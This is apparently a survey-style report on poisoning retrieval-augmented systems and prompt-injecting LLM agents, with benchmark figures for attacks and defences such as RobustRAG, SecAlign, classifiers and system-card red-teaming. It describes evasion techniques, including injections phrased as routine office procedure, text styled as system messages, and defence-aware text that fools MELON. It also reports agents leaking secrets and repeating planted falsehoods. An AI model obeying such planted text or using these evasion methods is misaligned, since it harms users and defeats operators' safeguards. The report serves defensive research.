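In their main experiment, Zou and colleagues used a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages and planted five passages for each of 100 questions. The system fetched five passages per question. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 each gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. With a store of about 21 million passages, the rate was still 95%. The developer's standing instructions told the model to answer from the passages it was given, so it was following those instructions when it repeated the falsehoods.

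Planted text appeared in the results for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers, so an operator who monitored the system's general accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

The high success rate depends partly on how many passages were planted and fetched. The attacker planted five passages and the system fetched five, so planted passages could fill all the results, and about 96% of the fetched passages were planted. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) objects that such a test doesn't show how a model reasons about conflicting evidence, because the model sees hardly any. Zou and colleagues also ran a test that was harder for the attacker, in which the system fetched 50 passages and at most five were planted. The attack still succeeded 41% of the time on one set of questions. An agent that could search repeatedly gave the attacker's answer to between 52% and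 72% of questions, depending on the set.

Simple defences did not help much. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because a model had written each planted passage separately. A filter for badly written text couldn't separate planted passages from genuine ones, since both were fluent.

### Tests on more realistic systems

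Many systems now include a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and puts the candidates in a new order. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained rerankers only on ordinary documents and found that they removed many planted passages anyway. The researchers also attached the question to every candidate, so that an attacker gained no advantage by including it. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, one of these rerankers had the following effect:

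| Planted text | Attack success without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give the wrong answer | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| False passage with the question attached, as in PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| False passage alone | 37.0% | 27.6% |

The reranker removed nearly all the instructions but reduced the success of plain falsehoods by only about a quarter. Rerankers are meant to promote passages that answer the question clearly and stay on the subject, whether or not the answer is true. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the planted text to suit the reranker, the attack worked again, even with a single planted document.

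Splitting documents into chunks also weakens older attacks, because it can separate the part that matches the question from the part that contains the false answer. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared each document's similarity to the question with that of its best-matching chunk. At the smallest chunk size tested, the best chunk of a PoisonedRAG document was typically only 32% as similar to the question as the whole document was. For documents written so that every chunk could stand alone, the figure was 81%. Chunking and reranking are therefore much less effective against attackers who plan for them.

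Korn tested complete systems in May 2026 with one planted passage per question, the hardest case for the attacker. All the systems used GPT-5-mini and answered the same 921 factual questions. For each question, an ordinary search that returned ten passages had found at least one with the right answer. Korn tried a plain false passage and a stronger one that also described sources with the correct answer as outdated. The stronger passage came from *CorruptRAG*, an attack introduced in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). The success rates below cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack.

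| System | Correct without attack | Success of plain falsehood | Success of stronger passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, one search | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Ten model copies that debate, one passage each | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive system that reads whole articles | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The two conditions explain the first row. The search returned the plain false passage for about 61.5% of questions, and plain RAG then repeated the falsehood 49.3% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 30.3%, close to the measured 30.7%. The search returned the stronger passage almost every time, which explains part of its advantage, but most of the advantage came from its attack on the other sources' credibility.

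The recursive system did best, but Korn can't tell why. It could have helped that the system typically had around 2,600 passages, so the planted one was heavily outnumbered, or that it wrote code to compare passages. The results may also be too favourable to all four systems, because GPT-5-mini had probably learned many of these Wikipedia facts in training and so was less likely to accept a false one. It wouldn't have that advantage with a fact it hadn't been trained on, such as a supplier's account number.

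The attacks also work on deep-research agents, the type that ShadowLeak targeted. Strangers can post on many of the sites these agents read. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that sites with user-written content supplied 17% to 23% of the URLs that three open agents retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in commercial systems.

More research steps can give the attacker more chances. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an offline test in which an agent running on the model Kimi-K3 compared portable power stations. Its first searches returned planted pages that introduced an invented quality measure. The agent then searched for that measure by name and found a planted laboratory report about it. It ranked the attacker's product first, although that product led on none of the four ordinary criteria. None of the pages contained an instruction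 to an AI system.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested two open agents and Google's Gemini Deep Research with credible-looking documents that supported false conclusions. Other models consistently classified the documents as misleading when they checked them separately, but the agents could still adopt the false conclusions during a long investigation. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, so the paper recommends checking evidence throughout.

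Like a planted memory, a planted document keeps its effect until someone removes it, so the fraudster's email can mislead Alice today and a colleague next month. The attacker does not need to predict the exact wording of their questions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 of 64 attack papers targeted questions or records that the attacker did not know in advance, but only 2 of 56 defence papers addressed that case.

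### Controlling what enters the store

The most direct defence is to limit who can add documents. Xu and colleagues found 42 papers whose main attack was to plant content before retrieval, and only four whose main defence protected the document store. A company can restrict its policy manual to a few editors and require a second person to approve each change. This would stop a stranger from planting a passage, but not necessarily an insider or someone using a stolen account. It doesn't work for a mailbox, since anyone who knows the address can add to it by sending an email. A company could keep mail in a separate store and leave it out of the search when someone asks about payment details.

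A provenance record shows who wrote a document, when and how it entered the store, and who has changed it since. The retrieval component has to attach this record to every chunk. If the company discovers that someone took over an employee's account, an administrator can use the records to find and remove everything that account added. Provenance can establish that a document came from a supplier, but the supplier can still be wrong or dishonest.

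With these records, a component can give some sources more weight than others. For Alice's question, it could rank a signed contract above an email from an unknown address. The component has to base the weight on the record, because an attacker can imitate an official style. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* found that apparent authority and style affected how often agents adopted a false conclusion, while search rank and documents beyond the first had little influence. A component can also treat all documents from one author as a single source, so that five emails from the fraudster count no more than one. This is harder on the open web, because one person can run many sites under different names.

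### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed a defence called RobustRAG, which assumes that some planted passages will be retrieved. In an ordinary system, one planted passage can influence how the model reads all the others. RobustRAG instead has the model answer from each passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it, and then combines the answers by a fixed rule.

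For a multiple-choice question, the rule is a majority vote. Suppose the system fetches *k* passages and the attacker has planted *m* of them, which push out the *m* lowest-ranked genuine ones. The remaining *k* − *m* genuine passages each give one vote or none. The attacker does most damage by adding all *m* votes to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if

lead among the genuine votes > *m*.

In Alice's case, with ten passages, the vote might go as follows:

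| Planted | Genuine votes for the right account | Genuine votes for the runner-up | Lead | Worst result | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 to 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 to 4 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 to 5 | No |

With one planted passage, nine genuine ones remain, and the outcome depends on how well they agree. With five planted passages, the five genuine ones can only tie the vote, even if they all agree. If one of the genuine passages doesn't mention an account, the fraudster wins by five votes to four. Before the planted votes are counted, the genuine passages can give the correct answer a lead of at most *k* − *m*, so a guarantee requires *m* to be less than half of *k*.

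Longer answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings with the same meaning. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. In the standard settings for short answers, if all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept, so one planted passage can't introduce a new keyword by itself. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

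Xiang and colleagues calculated how often RobustRAG guaranteed the right answer when one of ten retrieved passages was planted. With two small open models, the guarantee held for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. With five planted passages, it held for none of the short-answer questions. In tests with actual attacks, success rates reached over 90% without RobustRAG and at most 15% with it. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG and usually lost little accuracy when there was no attack.

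A certificate of this kind applies to one question, one model, a particular set of genuine passages and a stated number of planted ones. Within those limits, the answer stays correct whatever the planted passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows the defence. The certificate doesn't cover the search, so it doesn't guarantee that only one planted passage will be retrieved. Calculating it also requires clean passages and knowing the right answer, so the certified share describes a test set, and Alice can't use it to tell whether today's answer is safe.

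The vote also depends on most genuine passages being right. If the supplier really has changed banks and only one document reports it, the system will reject the correct answer. Questions that require facts from several passages are difficult too, because no single passage contains the answer. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting them into simpler questions.

How a system combines the answers matters as much as separating the passages. The debating system in Korn's test also gave each passage to a separate copy of the model, but each copy then received the others' answers and could revise its own. The planted passage could therefore influence the other copies, which may explain why the stronger attack still succeeded 45.5% of the time. However, Korn's version differed from the original design and gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack.

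### When the answer itself does the harm

Software that checks tool calls would not flag anything in Alice's case, because the assistant only made one permitted search and displayed some text. It sent nothing to an outside address and changed no records. Alice makes the payment herself, through the bank's website and with her own login, so removing every tool except search would not prevent it.

Asking for her approval doesn't help either if she relies on the same false summary to decide. If the assistant shows her the account number before sending a payment, the number will match what it told her earlier, so she has no reason to object.

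Telling a user that the retrieved documents disagree would give her a reason to doubt the answer, but systems rarely do this. Under the stronger attack in Korn's test, plain RAG gave the right answer and pointed out the contradiction in at most 7.5% of cases. The true figure is probably about half that, because the model used to classify the answers often misclassified them as containing such a warning.

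A company can avoid document search for facts that people act on. The assistant could use a fixed query template, like the one for payroll, to look up the account number in a supplier register that only two people may change. An email announcing a new account would have no effect until one of them had called the supplier on a known number. No such register exists for someone asking which power station to buy. Futurism quotes Chatha, a search-marketing consultant, on how easily a company can publish a ranking on its own website and put its own brand first.

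## Can training or filtering stop a model from obeying injected instructions?

An order to an AI assistant is easier to notice in a supplier's email than a false account number is. Developers therefore try to make models ignore such orders, through the prompt or training, or use a second model to catch them. These methods stop most attacks written in advance, but do much worse against an attacker who keeps rewriting the text until it works.

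### Marking text and ranking its sources

Spotlighting needs no training. The application puts marks around part of the input and tells the model how to treat the marked text. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that wraps tool results in delimiters, which mark where a stranger's text begins and ends in the email assistant's input. In a related method, prompt sandwiching, the application repeats the user's request after each tool result.

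He et al. tested spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One fixed attack that imitated a chat's format succeeded in 46.2% of 420 cases without a defence, 45.7% with spotlighting and 17.4% with sandwiching.

The instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists the levels as system, developer, user and tool responses. Developers train the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. If the user asks for a summary and an email tells the model to forward a message instead, the model should follow the user's request. The ranking gives less guidance when the email presents the forwarding as a step towards the summary, because the two instructions then don't obviously conflict.

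OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has had this training. He et al. attacked it with an automated search that could try up to 248 texts per task, and the model carried out the attacker's task in 37 of 40 cases (92.5%).

### Training on separate channels

StruQ separates instructions from data in the model's input and marks the boundary with special delimiters. A filter removes those delimiters from untrusted text so that an attacker can't forge them. StruQ's developers then fine-tune the model on examples with an instruction planted in the data, using the answer to the legitimate instruction as the target output. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes the same delimiter filter in SecAlign, StruQ's successor.

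StruQ resembles a parameterised query, but its software enforces only the delimiters. Whether the model ignores an instruction in the data channel depends on what it learned in training.

If *x* is an input that contains an injection and *y*⁺ is the answer to the legitimate instruction, StruQ minimises

*L* = −log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*).

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argues that this objective is incomplete because it only makes the right answer more likely. A model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens can write *V*ᴺ different answers of *N* tokens, so raising the probability of one has little effect on most others, including the answer the attacker wants.

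### Preference training on attacked examples

SecAlign therefore trains the model on a good and a bad answer to the same attacked input. The software builds each training example from two entries in a public collection of instructions:

1. It takes one entry, for instance an instruction to write a Python function, with the data "Determine whether a number is prime."
2. It adds the instruction from a second, random entry to the end of the data, for instance a question about whether dinosaurs exist.
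3. It records the Python function as the desirable answer *y*⁺ and the answer about dinosaurs as the undesirable answer *y*⁻.

Nobody has to write attacks or judge answers by hand. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one answer to another. Let π be the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The quantity to minimise is

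*L* = −log σ( β [ log (π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log (π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)) ] ).

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the good answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the bad answer. The loss falls as the first increases relative to the second. The constant β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. At the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training lowers the log-probability of the bad answer by 30 and leaves the good one unchanged, the loss falls to −log σ(3), or about 0.05.

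In the SecAlign experiments, the attacker tried to make the model print a fixed word. Attacks optimised against each model succeeded 97% of the time on an undefended Llama 3 8B, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. The tests used short texts and no tools.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the share of AgentDojo's user tasks the model completed as an agent fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. They found that because SecAlign's training always put the injection at the end of the data, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent's input may be the user's own request.

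Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data instead. It also uses the model's own answers as training examples, so that training changes the model's style less. The trained model completed 84.5% of user tasks, and AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 1.9% of cases, compared with 14.7% before training. Only this Llama model completed more tasks after training, and other models completed slightly fewer. In a simpler test without tools, an attacker with access to the weights still succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% on the undefended model.

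### Classifiers and hidden tests

An injection classifier is a separate model, usually small, that labels text as safe or suspicious. It can screen tool results before the agent reads them, or the agent's output. A developer can add one to any model without retraining that model, as Microsoft did with the classifier that the EchoLeak email got past.

The application must also decide what to do with flagged text. If it discards the whole tool result, the user loses the genuine emails along with the injection. In He and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, a classifier called PromptGuard cut the success rate of the chat-format attack from 46.2% to 0.2%. But the agent completed the user's task in only 16.2% of attacked cases, compared with 31.9% without the classifier.

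Two other detectors rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy task. If the agent makes the same tool call, the call was probably prompted by the text it read rather than by the user's request.

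### The Attacker Moves Second

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published attacks on twelve defences, including most of those above. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power who can query the defended system and adjust to its responses. All the attacks repeat the same loop: propose texts, score how close each comes to success, and use the best to write new ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways.

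- **Gradient methods** use the model's weights to work out which tokens to replace. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for language models and used them on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own results. Each session had five rounds, with 32 sessions for every sample.
- **Evolutionary search** has one model rewrite the most promising texts while another scores them from 1 to 10. It could send up to 800 queries per scenario.
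- **Human red-teaming**, in which people play the attacker, took the form of an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The evolutionary search ran on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table shows results for the seven defences that a developer can add to an existing model. The utility figures come from runs without an attack.

| Defence | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
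|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden test) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Three of the five remaining defences target prompt injection. The search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 96% of scenarios. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, mostly with text made to look like a system message. This may have worked because, as Ye and colleagues found, a model may judge a passage's role more by its style than by its markers. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker switched the model from one text-sorting task to another, and the model did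 the new task with over 80% accuracy.

The last two defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful content from a model. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and the gradient attack succeeded in 96% against RPO.

Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences made the models no more robust. The Gemini column fits this claim, but the GPT-5 Mini column does not, since spotlighting lowered the attack success rate there from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain a difference that large, though results also vary between runs of the search. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

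PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it nearly halved the agent's utility. Some defences also increased the number of queries needed to find an attack. In scenarios where the search succeeded, it typically took 14 queries against an undefended 70-billion-parameter Llama, 37 against the version trained with Meta-SecAlign, and 93 when PIGuard was added to that version.

People did better than the automated search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had one run. But the best individual who tried all 29 still did slightly better than the search, succeeding in 75%.

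### Why fixed attacks gave the wrong picture

AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who tested spotlighting on that model would have measured a 0% success rate with or without it. The search, however, found injected text that worked for 75% of scenarios on the undefended model.

Tests with fixed attacks also overestimate a defence that was designed against similar attacks. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train mostly on plain instructions from an unrelated task. Many of the texts that beat them and the classifiers read like ordinary office procedure and present the attacker's task as a step the assistant must complete before it can help the user. These texts don't ask the model to abandon the user's request, so repeating the request doesn't help. Debenedetti and colleagues predicted this weakness when they introduced AgentDojo. Classifiers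 have trouble too, because flagging every sentence that sounds like office procedure would block a lot of genuine mail.

Some developers had tested their own defences with optimised attacks, but these were usually general-purpose attacks with small budgets. Knowing how a defence works can make an attack more successful. Against MELON on Llama, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model had no details of the defence. With those details, it wrote text that behaved differently in MELON's two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

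A fixed test also measures an average over the wordings someone chose, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) measured how much the wording matters in August 2026. Rahman and Kim gave an agent a dummy secret, told it not to disclose the secret, and asked it to summarise a web page that contained an injection. GPT-4o refused all 200 injections from ten openly worded categories. When the injections described the same leak as routine technical work, for example by presenting the secret as a value that the request needed, GPT-4o leaked it in 40% of 160 trials, and in every trial with the two strongest versions.

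They wrote five paraphrases of one of those two versions, and the success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who tried three of them at random would have had a 96% chance of finding one that worked. Thirteen pages that used other technical pretexts failed in all 130 trials, so an attacker gains most from rewording a page that already works.

The rule against disclosure made little difference. Without it, GPT-4o still refused every openly worded request, and its leak rate on the reworded ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the variation between runs. Rahman and Kim conclude that the rewording worked by getting the model to treat the planted text as part of its task, not by overcoming a refusal.

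SecAlign didn't stop a small Llama agent from obeying the reworded requests. They succeeded in 32.5% of trials with SecAlign and 21.2% on the ordinary model, but results varied too much between runs for this difference to show which was more vulnerable. SecAlign did block a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the ordinary model obeyed it every time, so the researchers had set SecAlign up correctly.

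A classifier given a description of this kind of leak did far better, flagging all 80 reworded pages and no clean ones. That is a best case, because the classifier had the description in advance and nobody tried to evade it.

The study shows that wording alone can turn refusal into compliance, and the effect was large in five of the six models. But it was a small study, with 10 or 20 trials for each combination of model and wording, and the agent took only one step. All six models were old by August 2026, so the percentages can't be applied to current models.

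### Training on attacks found by search

If models trained on fixed attacks fail against new ones, developers can search for new attacks and train on those. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, did this by generating up to 240 candidate injections for each training input and keeping the strongest. They also corrected a flaw in the DPO objective. It holds the model close to π₀(*y* | *x*), the undefended model's behaviour on an attacked input, which is what the developer wants to change. If *x*′ is the same input without the injection, SecPO replaces this term with

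π₀(*y* | *x*′).

The reference is now the answer the undefended model would give without an attack. In effect, the new objective gives more weight to examples where the injection influenced that model most.

With up to 800 attempts per AgentDojo task, the attack search from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against a Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen3.6-27B and 8.8% against the SecPO version. These results are much better evidence that training helps than the earlier near-zero rates, because the attacker could adapt. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of ability on nine benchmarks.

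OpenAI uses a similar approach on a larger scale. Wallace and colleagues train an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside the models it attacks. The attacker earns a reward when an injection succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. They argue that fixed collections of attacks are too small and that models overfit to their patterns. They used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6, but still describe robustness as "far from solved".

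Training on a larger collection of attacks doesn't always produce a safer agent. He et al. compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained agents on each collection and tested them on 40 other tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The table gives the number of tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked. PIPETTE is the researchers' own method.

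| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying safe actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 8B, copying safe actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

In three of the four comparisons, PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent. Zorz (2026) leads his news report, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, with this result. He also notes that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model. Two of the three differences are only one or two tasks, so most of the evidence comes from the first row, where the gap of eight tasks is only borderline statistically significant.

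The proposed explanation is plausible because an automated attacker that finds one working trick, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, can earn more reward by repeating it than by looking for another. Both programs had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When He and colleagues sorted the attacks by technique, they found that both collections soon stopped adding new techniques. An agent trained on thousands of near-duplicates may learn to resist one trick and remain vulnerable to others.

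PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that the collection doesn't already cover. Its attacks produced the strongest agent in all four settings. However, PIPETTE also collected more attacks than either of the other methods on both models, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity.

The complete system also trains the agent to check whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. Against this system, attack searches of about 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks across three models. The model writing those attacks had only four billion parameters, whereas Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 queries. A stronger attacker might therefore do better.

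### One layer among several

Developers of these defences mostly don't present them as complete solutions. Discussing Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues write that prompt injection "is not solved". They argue that training adds no computation when the model runs, and that developers can combine it with classifiers and limits on what an agent may do. Nasr and colleagues also see some value in classifiers because they are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attacks.

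Training and filtering are useful because many attackers don't adapt to a particular product. The injections that Forcepoint found on live websites were aimed at any agent that read the page, and a low success rate for fixed attacks is relevant to injections like these. A determined attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise on it, as Radware did when it rewrote its ShadowLeak attack several times. Even then, a defence that forces the attacker to make more attempts gives the operator more chances to notice them.

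Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes how Anthropic defended Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, by training it on simulated injections, scanning untrusted content with classifiers, and having people search for weaknesses. When an adaptive attacker was then given 100 attempts in each test environment, about 1% of attempts succeeded, which Anthropic still called a "meaningful risk". The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be far higher, about 63% if the attempts were independent.

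Combining layers of defense helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. With a trained model that obeys 5% of injections and a classifier that misses 10%, only 0.5% would get past both if the failures were independent. But an attacker who tests text against the whole system keeps whatever passes both layers, and text that reads like office procedure can get past both. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several classifiers combined.

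A complete product can still be much harder to attack than its model alone. Rahman and Kim tried their reworded pages on ChatGPT and got no leaks in 48 trials, although GPT-4o had leaked up to 100% of the time when they used it directly. With so few trials, the true rate could be as high as 7.4%. They couldn't tell whether a filter, stricter instructions or a different model made the difference. In their own test agent, a list of permitted destinations blocked every leak to an outside address, regardless of the page's wording, because the check didn't use the page's text.

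## How often do injections succeed against the models of 2026?

Published attack success rates for recent models range from 0% to 100%, and the same model can do well on one test and badly on another. In September 2026, Anthropic reported two tests of Claude Fable 5.1. The first reused attacks that people had written against other models, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The second used an automated attacker that had trained on the 40 test scenarios. It made 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded at least once in 31 of them.

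A success rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards around the model. The rate also depends on the surface, meaning the kind of environment the agent works in. In coding tests, the agent reads and changes files. In computer use, it looks at screenshots and operates a graphical interface. A browser agent reads web pages, and connectors link an agent to services such as email.

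### Anthropic's results by surface

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's system cards, documents that a laboratory releases with a new model to describe how it tested that model. The series below runs from the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to the card for Fable 5.1. It does not include Fable 5.2, whose card Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The first figure in each pair is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second is the share of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. Except where marked in the table, the models wrote out their reasoning before acting ("thinking").

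| Model and date of card | Surface | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | Coding | Shade | 200 | 0.3% / 10.0% | 0.1% / 7.5% (Feb 2026 card) |
| Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | Computer use | Shade | 200 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | Browser | Anthropic's automated attacker | 100 | 8.0% of attempts | 1.4% of attempts |
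| Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | Coding | Shade | 200 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | Computer use | Stronger Shade | 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | 9.7% / 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 (thinking off) | Browser | Anthropic's automated attacker | 10 | 0.49% / 2.83% | 0.08% / 0.77% |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Coding | Retrained Shade | 200 | 7.03% / 57.5% | 2.09% / 37.5% |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Computer use | Shade, as used for Opus 4.7 | 200 | 7.14% / 50.0% | 5.11% / 57.1% |
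| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser | Professional red-teamers | 10 | 31.5% / 62.8% | 0.5% / 3.9% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Coding | Retrained Shade | 200 | 0.56% / 32.5% | 0.18% / 10.0% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Computer use | Shade | 200 | 0.54% / 7.1% | 0.25% / 7.1% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser | Professional red-teamers | 10 | 3.70% / 8.5% | 0% / 0% (auto mode) |
| Fable 5.1, Sept 2026 | Coding | Retrained Shade | 200 | 9.26% / 77.5% | 2.05% / 45.0% |

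The most common safeguards in the table are probes, small detectors that use the model's internal activations to flag tool results that look like injections. Auto mode combines these probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

Several figures reported in the press match the table, but some reports misdescribed the tests behind them. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote that an attack which always failed against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment reached a 78.6% success rate when moved to a graphical interface. The two figures actually come from different attacks. Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger computer-use attacker because Opus 4.5 had resisted the old one completely. The old attacker also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with thinking in computer use. Much of the difference therefore comes from the attacker, so the two figures can't show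 how much riskier a graphical interface is.

The coding result didn't stay at zero for long either. By the spring, Shade could not find successful attacks on Anthropic's newest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version against Opus 4.6 and older models. That version succeeded in 57.5% of the coding scenarios against Opus 4.8.

Browser attacks also succeeded more often on a harder test. Their success rate against Opus 4.8 was near zero on Anthropic's automated browser test. Anthropic then hired professional red-teamers to find new attacks in more complex web environments, and the success rate on the new test was 31.5%. The red-teamers developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on the other models, so VentureBeat was wrong to describe the 31.5% as the result of an attacker adapting to the model in real time. An attacker who had practised on Opus 4.8 might have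 done better.

The 31.5% figure is the share of attempts that succeeded when skilled people had written the attacks and Anthropic had made sure the agent saw them. It doesn't measure how often visits to hostile pages end in a hijacking.

Safeguards made a large difference in the browser and a smaller one in computer use. On Opus 4.8, they lowered the share of successful attempts in computer use from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the share of scenarios with at least one successful attempt rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. That rise is probably noise, because it came from one scenario out of 14, in which a single attempt in 200 succeeded.

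The column without safeguards is the relevant starting point for someone building an email assistant on Anthropic's API. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% browser figure applies to Anthropic's own products, and that developers who use the model directly don't get those products' safeguards.

Results can also change when a test is repeated. Shade broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios on Opus 5 in July and 27 in September. Anthropic disclosed that some models labelled "without thinking" in Gray Swan's earlier runs had been thinking, but both of these figures come from runs with thinking. Unlike the July tests, the September tests let a safety classifier hand some requests to the older Opus 4.8, as happens in Anthropic's products. Opus 4.8 had done much worse on this test, so the handovers may explain part of the rise and part of Fable 5.1's poor coding result. But on Gray Swan's other benchmark,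 the handovers made no measurable difference.

### Why a small rate can grow with repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

In the best-known example, the injection success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

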